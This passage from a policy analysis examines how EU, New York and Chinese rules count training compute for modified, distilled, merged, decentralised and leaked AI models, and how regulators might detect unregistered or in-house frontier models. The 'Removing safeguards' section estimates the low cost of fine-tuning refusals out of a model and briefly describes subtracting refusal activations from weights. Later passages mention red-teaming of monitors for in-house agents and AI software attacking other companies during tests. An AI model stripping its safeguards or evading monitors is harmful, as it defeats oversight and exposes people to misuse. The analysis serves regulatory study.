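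A company that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model by modifying it only has to document its changes and the data it added. A company that becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model this way takes on all the duties for that class, including notifying the Commission. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently exceed the one-third threshold, and its FAQ describes such cases as exceptional.

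The rule can leave a model without a responsible provider. Suppose one firm trains a base model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using 2 × 10^24 more. Under the annex to the guidelines, a model's total includes the compute used to produce any existing weights it builds on, so the modified model's total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold for systemic risk. But the second firm isn't a provider, because it added less than a third of the original compute, and the first firm's own model is below the threshold. Neither firm seems to have to notify anyone. If the second firm had added 3.5 × 10^24, it would have become the provider of a model with a total of 1.25 × 10^25 and would have had to give notice.

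If three firms modify a model in turn, and each adds 30 per cent to what it receives, the total more than doubles without any firm passing the threshold.

### Whose compute counts in New York

New York has no separate rule for those who modify existing models. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), the 10^26 operations that make a frontier model include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The definition doesn't specify who must have carried out the original run. The law firm Davis Polk also describes the count as combined, but doesn't resolve this question. The question probably matters in California too, because New York's definition is nearly a copy of California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*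 (2026) points out.

The duties fall on a "frontier developer", defined as a person who has trained or started training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. On the natural reading of those words, another firm's compute can count towards whether a modified model is a frontier model, but not towards whether the person who modified it is a frontier developer.

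The narrower reading of "frontier developer" seems better, though no court has had to choose. The argument for the broader reading is that the definition refers back to the way the law counts compute for a model, and that count includes the original training run. But on that reading, anyone who materially changed an open-weight model above 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer, even a student with a few rented chips. They would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Legislators who had just narrowed the bill are unlikely to have wanted that.

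### One modified model under each regime

Take a base model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Another company downloads it and adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The total is

$$9.9 \times 10^{25} + 0.2 \times 10^{25} = 1.01 \times 10^{26}$$

| Rule | Comparison | Result for the second company |
|---|---|---|
| EU, original compute known | 2 × 10^24 against 3.3 × 10^25 | Not a provider |
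| EU, original compute unknown | 2 × 10^24 against 3.3 × 10^24 | Not a provider |
| New York, if the original run counts | 1.01 × 10^26 against 10^26 | Frontier developer, which must register if its revenue is above $500 million |
| New York, if only its own compute counts | 2 × 10^24 against 10^26 | No duty |
| China | Has it changed the weights, and can the mainland public use the service? | Generally a full filing if the service is public |

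In the EU, the second company has added only 2 per cent, so it does not have to notify the Commission. The base model's developer would have had to, so the Commission would know about the base model but not necessarily the model derived from it.

On the narrower reading of New York's law, this model would not make either company a frontier developer. The first company used just under 10^26 operations, and the second used a fiftieth of that amount. If one company had done all the training, it would clearly have been covered.

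In China, anyone who changes a model's weights generally has to make a full filing, even for a brief fine-tune. The Chinese rule is therefore much better at catching small modifications, provided that whoever made them offers the modified model to the public.

### Removing safeguards

The most worrying modifications can be the cheapest. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of examples in which it answers requests it would normally refuse. By the usual formula, this takes

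$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{7} = 4.2 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP}$$

An H100 chip running at 40 per cent utilisation does that much arithmetic in about three hours, although a model of this size needs more than one chip's memory. The total is nearly 8,000 times smaller than the lower of the EU's two fallback thresholds. Some people skip the training and instead find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal, then subtract it from the weights.

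*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) collected 12,360 Hugging Face repositories connected with models modified in this way, including merges, data sets and copies uploaded by other users. For 777 of them, it could not identify where the base model came from.

Models of Chinese origin rose from 1 per cent of the new repositories in early 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, and have since made up about half. The study attributes the rise mainly to the popularity of Qwen. The rise also means that a Chinese filing, including its tests of what a model refuses, may provide little information about the versions of that model used abroad.

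The EU's one-third mark is only an indicator, so removing safeguards could still count as a significant change in systemic risk. But the Commission makes people who make large modifications responsible on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee what they will do. By the same logic, the provider of an open-weight model should foresee that people will strip out its refusals and allow for this in its own risk assessment. That is probably the only workable arrangement, since the AI Office can't supervise thousands of hobbyists.

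### Distillation and merging

Distillation separates a model's abilities from its compute count. Say a teacher model with 400 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens of text, and a developer uses them to train a student with 8 billion parameters. Writing takes two operations per parameter for each token and training takes six:

$$2 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{12} + 6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{12} \approx 8.5 \times 10^{23}$$

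That is less than a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Commission counts the compute used to generate the text if the text isn't public, but not the compute used to train the teacher model.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself. According to Cooley, the amended law dropped that clause. The clause had a drawback, since it could have covered a tiny model trained only to sort emails. But without it, a small but capable distilled model can fall outside the law, no matter how much the original model cost to train.

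Merging can produce a new model without any training. In the simplest method, a developer averages the corresponding parameters of two models. The Commission includes the compute used to produce the combined weights in the merged model's total, so a merger of two separate models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

People usually merge models that share an ancestor, because otherwise the parameters don't line up. If two fine-tunes of the same 9 × 10^24 base each added 10^23, adding their totals gives 1.82 × 10^25, but this counts the base twice. Counting it once gives 9.2 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The guidelines don't specify which calculation to use. It is also unclear how the one-third rule applies to a firm that merged two models without training either. The problem is limited for now, since Laufer and colleagues found that merges are much rarer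 than other derivatives.

### Judging a modification by what it changes

A regulator could instead check whether the modified model behaves differently. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to do this. It is an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre and doesn't represent the Commission's position.

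They prefer to compare capability profiles. An evaluator scores each model in four broad cognitive domains, then adds up the differences between the two models' scores to get the distance between them. If the original scores 4, 4, 3 and 2 and the modified version scores 4, 5, 3 and 3, the distance is 2. If a later modifier raises one of the scores by another point, the distance from the original becomes 3. Small improvements by successive modifiers therefore add up, as long as the evaluator keeps comparing with the original, whereas under the one-third rule each modifier starts afresh.

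The alternative is to compare the models' answers to individual test questions. The study suggests a measure that corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

If two models agree 90 per cent of the time and independent models of the same accuracy would agree 70 per cent of the time, the score is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. This method is better at finding narrow changes, but the result depends heavily on the choice of questions.

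The preferred method, comparing capability profiles, is unsuitable for detecting removed safeguards. An uncensored model may be exactly as capable as its parent and differ only in which requests it refuses, so its capability profile would barely change. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise this and suggest adding a profile of the model's "propensities", but leave the details for later work. Until then, comparing the two models' answers to a set of dangerous requests would be more useful.

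They set no threshold for either method because they regard that as a policy decision. Full testing of every derivative on Hugging Face would be far too expensive. They therefore suggest finding cheaper indicators, such as the amount of compute or data, and checking by experiment how well these predict changes in behaviour. The one-third rule is such an indicator, though the Commission justifies it as an expectation rather than a measured result.

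Legal researchers have also proposed a database of models and their modifications, joint testing by the original developer and the modifier, and simpler compliance for small companies. Joint testing makes sense when two companies have a contract, but it is less realistic for an open-weight developer that doesn't know who is using its model.

### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

A modifier may also fail to mention that it started from someone else's model. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, launched a coding model called Composer 2. Users noticed references to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and asked Cursor to explain. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

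In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described an authorised partnership through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explains that Cursor trained it further on a large body of code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor also started from Kimi K2.5 for the next version, Composer 2.5.

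Composer 2 may be one of the few modifications to pass the EU's one-third mark. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base. If so, Cursor added three times the original amount, nine times what the rule requires. (VentureBeat also reports the quarter as a share of all the compute, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports it as a share of pretraining. On either account, Cursor's own part is well above a third.)

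It may have passed the threshold for systemic risk as well. On Robinson's figure, the total would exceed 10^25 FLOP if Kimi K2.5 had used more than 2.5 × 10^24. The base has 32 billion active parameters, so that would take

$$\frac{2.5 \times 10^{24}}{6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10})} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{13}$$

or 13 trillion tokens, slightly fewer than DeepSeek used for V3. Cursor could argue that a specialised coding model isn't general-purpose. But it seems quite possible that a company known for its code editor became the provider of a systemic-risk model by modifying one that may have been below the threshold.

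A notice to the Commission would probably have revealed the base model, since Cursor would have had to explain how it estimated the total. Instead, users found the connection through leftover references that a more careful company would have removed.

### Testing whether one model came from another

Provenance tests use evidence that is harder to remove. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behaviour intact. The tester sends the same varied, random prompts to the suspect model and its supposed parent and records how often their outputs match. Unrelated models sometimes match, so the tester also compares the suspect with a set of control models. A statistical test then shows whether the suspect matches its supposed parent more often than coincidence would explain.

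If a suspect model matched the supposed parent on 70 per cent of prompts and the controls on 40 to 50 per cent, that would be good evidence of descent, given enough prompts. A 48 per cent match with the supposed parent would not be evidence either way. The tester needs only the models' outputs, so the method can work even when a developer keeps the suspect model on its own servers.

A base developer can also use its training records to check whether another model derives from its own. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) builds on the observation that every training example leaves some trace in a model, but later examples partly overwrite earlier ones. Since developers shuffle their data at random, the order of the examples is specific to one training run. If text from a suspect model still reflects that order, the model is unlikely to be independent of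 the run. A regulator would need the base developer to supply the order, and a registration duty could require companies to keep a record of it.

The tests' accuracy for a regulator is uncertain because researchers have mostly tried them on small models with declared base models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) used popular models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and excluded any that didn't declare a base model. *Witness Overlap* (2026) used 160 descendants from 16 families, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters in total, 130 times as many. Researchers need declared base models to check the tests' results, but a regulator would be looking for developers who don't declare one.

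Heavier training also makes it harder to tell which model a derivative came from. Comparing outputs works best when the modifier has changed little, but a modifier that passes the EU's one-third threshold has probably changed a lot. Reconstructing a whole family tree is harder still. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that the researcher has every intermediate model and that each model has one parent. The first assumption fails if a company kept a version private, and the second fails if a model was made by merging others.

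Even a fairly accurate test would produce many false alarms in a wide search. If 100 out of 10,000 models descended from a particular base, a test that found 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would flag 90 descendants and 99 unrelated models. An official could use that result to decide which companies to ask for training records, but would need the records before imposing a fine.

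## Developers that are anonymous or have no company

Cursor was easy to question about its model because it has customers, an office and a vice-president who answers questions in public. A registration duty likewise depends on an identifiable person or company to file the form and pay the fine for not filing it. There may be no obvious candidate for models that strangers train together over the internet, or for models posted online under a made-up name.

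### Training runs spread over the internet

Training normally takes place in data centres because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 by the ordinary method would take 5,000 years over home internet connections. Decentralised runs avoid this delay by communicating rarely. Each participant usually trains its own copy of the model for a while, then sends out only the overall change in the parameters. The participants average these changes, update their copies and continue training.

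The start-up Prime Intellect organised the INTELLECT-1 run, for which 30 companies and individuals supplied up to 112 H100 chips at once, in five countries. The machines worked independently of each other for about 38 minutes at a time, according to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024).

Nous Research, another start-up, organised the training of Consilience on its Psyche network. The company's post *The Next Phase of Psyche* says that programs on the Solana blockchain (a shared public ledger) coordinate the work "with no human intermediary". But it also announces that Nous is moving on from Consilience and lists what Psyche will train next, so humans evidently still make the decisions a regulator would care about.

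The largest training run by published compute seems to be Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). The company Covenant AI organised it on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own token, TAO. Anyone could join without approval, though the project expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes, compressed their changes to the model more than 146-fold and exchanged them in about 70 seconds. Software tested whether each contribution improved the model and left out the bad ones. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with about 17 in an average round.

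*Agora* (2026) reports a more recent run, Pluralis-8B, which used mostly consumer graphics cards. It splits the model between participants, so nobody ever holds all the weights.

| Model | Organiser | Machines | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP (6*ND*) | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 30 providers | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 1/170 |
| Consilience | Nous Research | Approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1/35 |
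| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | At least 70 participants | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1/21 |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | 330 machines, plus a few of the operator's | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 1/390 |

0G Labs (2026) claims the size record for a model with 107 billion parameters that it trained with China Mobile in 2025. Parameter count alone doesn't determine how much compute the run used.

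Prime Intellect's second model, INTELLECT-2, is harder to place in the table because it started from QwQ-32B, a finished model from Alibaba. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how strangers' machines generated practice answers, which Prime Intellect's own trusted machines used to update the weights. Alibaba reported 18 trillion training tokens for the Qwen2.5 series behind QwQ, which implies about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with 32 billion parameters. A collective can therefore get a third of the way to the EU's threshold by downloading a finished model.

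The newest large project has no total to report. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a 70-day contest on Bittensor in the summer of 2026. Competitors took the current best model, trained it however they liked on whatever hardware and data they chose, and replaced it if theirs was measurably better. No one had to record the compute. An outsider can still put a limit on it. The model has 8.6 billion parameters, so reaching 10^25 would take

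$$\frac{10^{25}}{6 \times (8.6 \times 10^{9})} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{14} \text{ tokens}$$

Teutonic-I is almost certainly below the threshold. Its best version was the contest's 191st winner, after 60 days. To reach the threshold, each winner would have had to train on about a trillion tokens in seven and a half hours on average, which would take nearly 5,000 H100s. If a contest produced a much larger model, officials could be unable to tell whether it was above the threshold.

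### The upload of "miqu"

In January 2024, a Hugging Face user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b, and an anonymous user linked to it on the message board 4chan the same day, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. People who tried it found it about as good as Mistral's best open model, or better, and began to suspect that Mistral had made it.

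Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed this. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes him saying that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old model. Mistral may have used the watermark to identify whose copy it was, but Mensch didn't explain how the company had found the source. Mistral had built the model on Meta's Llama 2. Mensch did not demand its removal and only suggested, on the model's page, that the uploader consider giving credit.

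The public traced the model by its behaviour, and Mistral then chose to acknowledge it. If Mistral had said nothing, a provenance test might have linked the model to the company, but only because its other models were available for comparison. The test would have had nothing to compare against if the developer had no earlier models.

Hugging Face could have deleted the page, blocked exact copies of the files and kept the account's e-mail address and connection records for a court. These steps would not have removed the copies people had already downloaded. A careful uploader can also use a throwaway e-mail address and hide where they are connecting from.

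A leaked model may be registered. If it is above the EU's threshold, its developer should already have notified the Commission, and the difficulty would be matching the leaked file to the notice. The law is much less useful when the developer is anonymous.

### Who could carry the duty

The organising company is the natural choice to register the model or notify regulators, because it chooses the architecture and usually the data, and so can estimate the compute before the run starts. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models take roughly this view of joint projects. The provider is normally the coordinator, though it can be the consortium itself.

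On Bittensor, several bodies share the organiser's role. CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO* explains that the Opentensor Foundation controls the underlying blockchain, while the owner of each "subnet", a section of the network devoted to one task, pays a fee and sets the subnet's rules. The subnet owner is the closest thing to a developer, but owners can leave. A month after announcing its model, Covenant AI withdrew from Bittensor on 10 April 2026 following a dispute over governance, according to Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit*. The subnet continued under the name Teutonic, and BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes its plan for a far larger model. A law would need to attach the duty to whoever runs the subnet at the time.

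Token holders are a poor choice to bind, because many buy a token on an exchange as an investment and cannot name any model the network has trained. There is a better case for binding those who vote on what the network does.

People who lend their machines know what their own chips are doing but not the size of the whole run. They could reasonably be required to check for a registration number before joining, as business customers would be under McKernon and colleagues' proposal. They are sometimes easier to find than the word "permissionless" suggests. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American company that presumably knows who pays for the accounts.

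The uploader may only be passing on someone else's file, as "Miqu Dev" was. A host such as Hugging Face is easy to reach and could refuse very large files from anonymous uploaders, though it can't work out the training compute from the file.

When the developer is unknown, the best fallback is to put the duty on businesses that sell access to the model, as China already does with its filing duty. But a duty on sellers applies only after the model is released, so it comes late.

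### European and New York rules for a collective

The AI Act's definition of a provider covers individuals and any "other body" as well as companies, so lacking a company does not by itself exempt a developer. Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, in writing, before putting a general-purpose model on the market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and responds to the AI Office. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

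Appointing a representative works for a foreign company that wants to comply, but an anonymous group has nobody to sign the appointment. Few firms would agree to represent a client they couldn't identify. The representative is also mainly a point of contact, because the fines for general-purpose models apply to the provider.

Open-source developers do not need a representative if their licence lets anyone use, change and share the model and they publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use. They also do not have to provide the technical documentation, but they must still provide a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Covenant-72B, trained with 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP and released under an Apache licence, would probably qualify. A model with Pluralis-8B's design would not qualify if its weights stayed within the network instead of being published.

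The exemption ends when a model enters the systemic-risk class. A collective that trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP would have to notify the Commission and appoint a representative, even if the model's licence is fully open. Below that threshold, developers who make money from the model also lose the exemption under the Commission's guidelines. It is unclear whether this includes a group whose token rises in price when its model does well, which matters for most of the blockchain projects.

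New York's register covers only developers with revenue above $500 million, so it would leave out nearly all of these groups even if they trained much larger models. Bittensor's tokens had a total market value of about $3 billion when CVJ.CH described the network, but that figure is not revenue.

The revenue test also excludes well-funded projects that sell nothing. In September 2026 the open research project Marin began training a model with 23 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens, using computing time donated by the family foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). That is about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. The run isn't internet-wide and its organisers are open about it, but it shows that donated computing time can support training at this scale.

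### The Ooki DAO judgment

A US court has already dealt with an online group that had not registered, though the case concerned financial trading. The group, the Ooki DAO, was a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a type of group whose members usually run shared software by voting with tokens. In 2021 the company bZeroX gave control of its trading software to what became the Ooki DAO. One of bZeroX's founders had told the community that the founders would then be unable to do anything when regulators asked them to comply.

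The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, sued the DAO in a federal court in California in September 2022, alleging, among other things, that it had acted as a broker without registering. The DAO had no office to send the papers to, so the CFTC delivered them through the help box on the DAO's website and a post in its forum. The judge also told the CFTC to serve an identifiable token holder if it could, and the agency served the two founders. He then held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, which California law allows others to sue.

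The DAO never appeared in court. In June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment for $643,542, banned the group from trading and registering, and ordered it to take down its website.

To collect the money, the CFTC could pursue the DAO's treasury and anything others held for it, but it could not simply bill each token holder, because the judgment was against the group. A bank will freeze an account on a court's order, but a treasury controlled only by token votes has no bank, so the court needs to find an exchange or a person with the keys. It isn't clear that the DAO ever paid. The CFTC had more success with the parties it could name, bZeroX and its founders, who had agreed to pay $250,000 in a settlement.

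A default judgment from one trial court is weak authority, because the defendant did not argue the case. But in 2024 another federal judge in California let a claim go ahead against three investment firms on the theory that they were partners in a different group, the Lido DAO. If courts accept that theory, large investors in an AI collective could become personally liable, which would give them a good reason to make sure someone files.

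### Whether a large run still needs an organiser

The usual reply is that training a frontier model takes so much money and equipment that there will always be a visible organisation to regulate. The researcher Ege Erdil, in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, considers it almost impossible to train such a model on a network of ordinary computers, though it might be possible across several small data centres. Covenant-72B is consistent with his view, since a server with eight B200s is not an ordinary computer. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, compares Covenant-72B with models from 2023 or 2024. Prime Intellect went back to a central cluster for its larger third model.

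Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest decentralised training runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. In December 2025, it estimated that frontier runs still used about a thousand times as much compute, and it doubts that decentralised runs will catch up this decade.

A legal threshold, however, stays fixed as frontier models grow. If the compute used in decentralised runs kept growing twentyfold a year from Covenant-72B in March 2026, a run would pass 10^25 in about a year and 10^26 around the end of 2027. The trend may already be slowing. It implied a run of about 3.5 × 10^24 by November 2026, but Pluralis-8B didn't come close, and Teutonic-I very probably didn't either.

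The cost is no longer prohibitive either. Lidin and colleagues' figures imply that Covenant-72B took roughly 260,000 chip-hours. At the same efficiency, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 5.5 million chip-hours and cost $22 million, assuming a rent of $4 per chip-hour. An organiser that pays in crypto tokens doesn't need that money in advance, provided people still want the tokens. The token TAO fell about 15 per cent when Covenant AI left, according to Own Your Mind. Volunteers may not need to be paid. Epoch AI estimates that the protein-research project Folding@home once had enough donated computing power for a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

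A decentralised model that passed the threshold would probably be weaker than its compute suggests, because training across many separate places uses compute less efficiently. Epoch AI roughly estimates, by extrapolating from tests with eight participants, that training with 10,000 would take six times as much compute to reach the same performance. On that estimate, a decentralised run of 10^25 FLOP would perform about as well as a data-centre run of 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

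The reply is still right that these projects are visible, because a project that wants to use strangers' machines has to advertise for them. All these runs have had named people or companies behind them, including Teutonic-I, whose report lists four authors. Officials will probably know whom to contact for the next few years. The EU can require such a group to notify it once a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, but New York would have to drop its revenue test before it could register one.

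## Finding frontier models that were never registered

Unlike a decentralised project, a company with its own data centre doesn't have to advertise for machines. If the company fails to register a model, a regulator has to find it from other evidence, and how much there is depends on who uses the model.

The easiest case is an unregistered model that the public can use. Officials can try it themselves and only have to show that the law covers it. If a company offers the model under a code name or another company's name, officials also have to work out who trained it. The hardest case is a model that only the developer's own staff use, because outsiders may have no reason to think it exists.

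### Which rules cover in-house models

Companies use their most advanced models in-house for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Staff may also have a version of a public model with extra capabilities or weaker safety filters. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and note that an in-house model may be able to read private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Officials would therefore learn little from a public model's register entry about the version its developer uses.

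The table combines Kwon and Casper's comparison of Western rules with China's exemption.

| Rule | Are in-house models covered? | What officials receive | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Disputed | The company's general safety framework and incident reports, with a Model Report only when the model goes on the market | When in-house use counts as being on the market |
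| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Confidential quarterly risk summaries, incident reports | What counts as using a model "extensively" |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, for large developers with a link to the state | The same, plus the company's entry in the register | The same |
| S. 2938 (a bill in Congress) | Arguably | Code, training data and weights, on request | How officials would know whom to ask |
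| China's Interim Measures | No, unless the mainland public can use the service | Nothing | – |

Both state laws require a large developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model extensively in-house. Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company depends on the results. S. 2938's ban on releasing untested models would not affect a company that never intended to release its model.

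Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, sets out the arguments for and against the Act covering models that a company uses only internally. The main argument against coverage is that the Act applies to a general-purpose model once its provider places it on the market, and excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. The argument for coverage that he finds more persuasive is that the Act covers systems a company puts into service for its own use, and under Recital 97 a model inside such a system counts as being on the market. Companies rarely use a bare model, and usually build it into a system with tools and permissions.

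The same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes, which seems to cover a model that only helps with research. But it also provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission could therefore argue that the exemption doesn't apply to the most capable models, though no court has decided the question.

Officials also face a practical problem, which Kwon and Casper describe as circular. Officials need to know a model's training compute, capabilities or use to establish that a law applies, but they often can't demand this information until they have established that the law applies. With New York's register, officials will at least know which companies to ask.

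### How outsiders have learned of unreleased models

Most of what the public knows about in-house models comes from their developers, usually after release. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, according to the model's system card (a safety report that accompanies a release), which Pistillo cites. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes staff using several unfinished versions, more widely over time. Similar documents show that Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were also in use before release.

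Pistillo also mentions AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models and announced in May 2025. By then, Google had been using one of the agent's solutions in its data centres for over a year.

Some developers disclose more, and sooner. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model before releasing it and revealed a large jump in the model's hacking ability. Anthropic also let David Rein, of the testing organisation METR, spend three weeks attacking some of the systems it uses to monitor its in-house agents, and he found several new weaknesses. Outsiders get this kind of access only if the company agrees.

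Accidents can also reveal what a company is doing in-house. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both had to admit that their software had attacked other companies during tests, and the EU asked both for information, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The victim of such an attack may report it even if the developer stays silent. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said that a company which considers its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. A company that took this advice might keep using the system in-house, where its duties under the AI Act are least certain.

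Charnock and colleagues want developers to report on in-house models regularly. A developer would explain how these models relate to its public ones, how long they work without human direction and what share of the company's internal computing they use. It would also report scores on tests of AI research ability after each major update, or every 90 days if that came sooner. The researchers acknowledge that public reports could reveal a company's plans and push its rivals to move faster, so they would send the sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outsiders. Officials would learn much more from these reports than from New York's list of companies, provided the developers were honest.

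### Estimating training compute from outside

Outsiders can often estimate whether a public model has crossed a compute threshold. The research group Epoch AI, which has more than 3,700 models in its database, describes its three methods for doing this in *Estimation*.

The method it prefers is to count the operations from the model's size and training data. In 2024 the Saudi oil company Aramco announced a model called Metabrain, with 250 billion parameters and seven trillion "data points". If each data point was a token, the usual formula gives

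$$6 \times (2.5 \times 10^{11}) \times (7 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.05 \times 10^{25}$$

Metabrain comes from a company few people think of as an AI developer, but its estimated training compute is just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Even Epoch AI's most reliable class of estimate has a 90 per cent range of a factor of three either way. With that margin, Metabrain could have used anything from 3.5 × 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

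The second method uses the hardware and the running time. OpenAI reported that its 2020 image model, ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 days of work on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. To turn that into operations, Epoch AI had to assume which number format OpenAI had used, which determines the chip's peak speed, and how much of that speed the chips achieved. It assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30 per cent:

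$$2{,}500 \times 86{,}400 \times (1.25 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.3 \approx 8.1 \times 10^{21}$$

If the chips had achieved 50 per cent, the total would be 1.35 × 10^22. Not knowing the number format can matter more. For another model, MedBERT, Epoch AI estimates that this could change the result by up to a factor of four. The uncertainty is much greater when outsiders also have to guess the number of chips or the length of the run. Epoch AI classes such estimates as speculative and gives them a 90 per cent range of a factor of 31 either way. For an estimate of 10^25, that range runs from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26.

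When a developer publishes neither kind of detail, Epoch AI works backwards from test scores:

1. It collects scores on standard tests for models whose training compute is known.
2. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve showing how scores rise with compute.
3. It finds the point on each curve that matches the unknown model's score and reads off the compute.
4. It takes the median of the results from all the tests.

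Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.

| Model | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimate from test scores |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

An official who relied on test scores would have accused Alibaba of failing to notify the Commission of Qwen2.5 72B, which was below the threshold. To allow for a fivefold error, the estimate would need to be above 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The method also tends to overestimate the training compute of newer models, because better algorithms achieve the same score with less compute. Epoch AI doesn't use it for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores depend partly on how long they work on each answer.

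### How many models are above 10^25

Epoch AI has also searched for models above the EU's threshold. It reviewed recent releases from companies known to have enough chips to train them, looked for high scores on general and Chinese leaderboards, and checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It found 33, and it couldn't rule out another 22 that were probably below the threshold. This seems to be the latest published count, though its newest models date from mid-2025.

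The evidence for the 33 is uneven. Epoch AI describes nine of the estimates as high-precision, fourteen as low-precision and ten as speculative. The speculative group includes well-known models such as o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. For the speculative estimates, Epoch AI relied mainly on the model's performance and how many chips or how much money its developer had.

The number has almost certainly risen since then. Epoch AI has projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It warns that it is less likely to catalogue models well behind the frontier, because developers document them less and they attract less attention.

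Outsiders can't check the 33 models against an official list, because the Commission's list of models with systemic risk doesn't seem to be available and no other register sorts models by training compute. They therefore can't tell from a model's presence in Epoch AI's catalogue whether its developer has registered it.

### Models without a name

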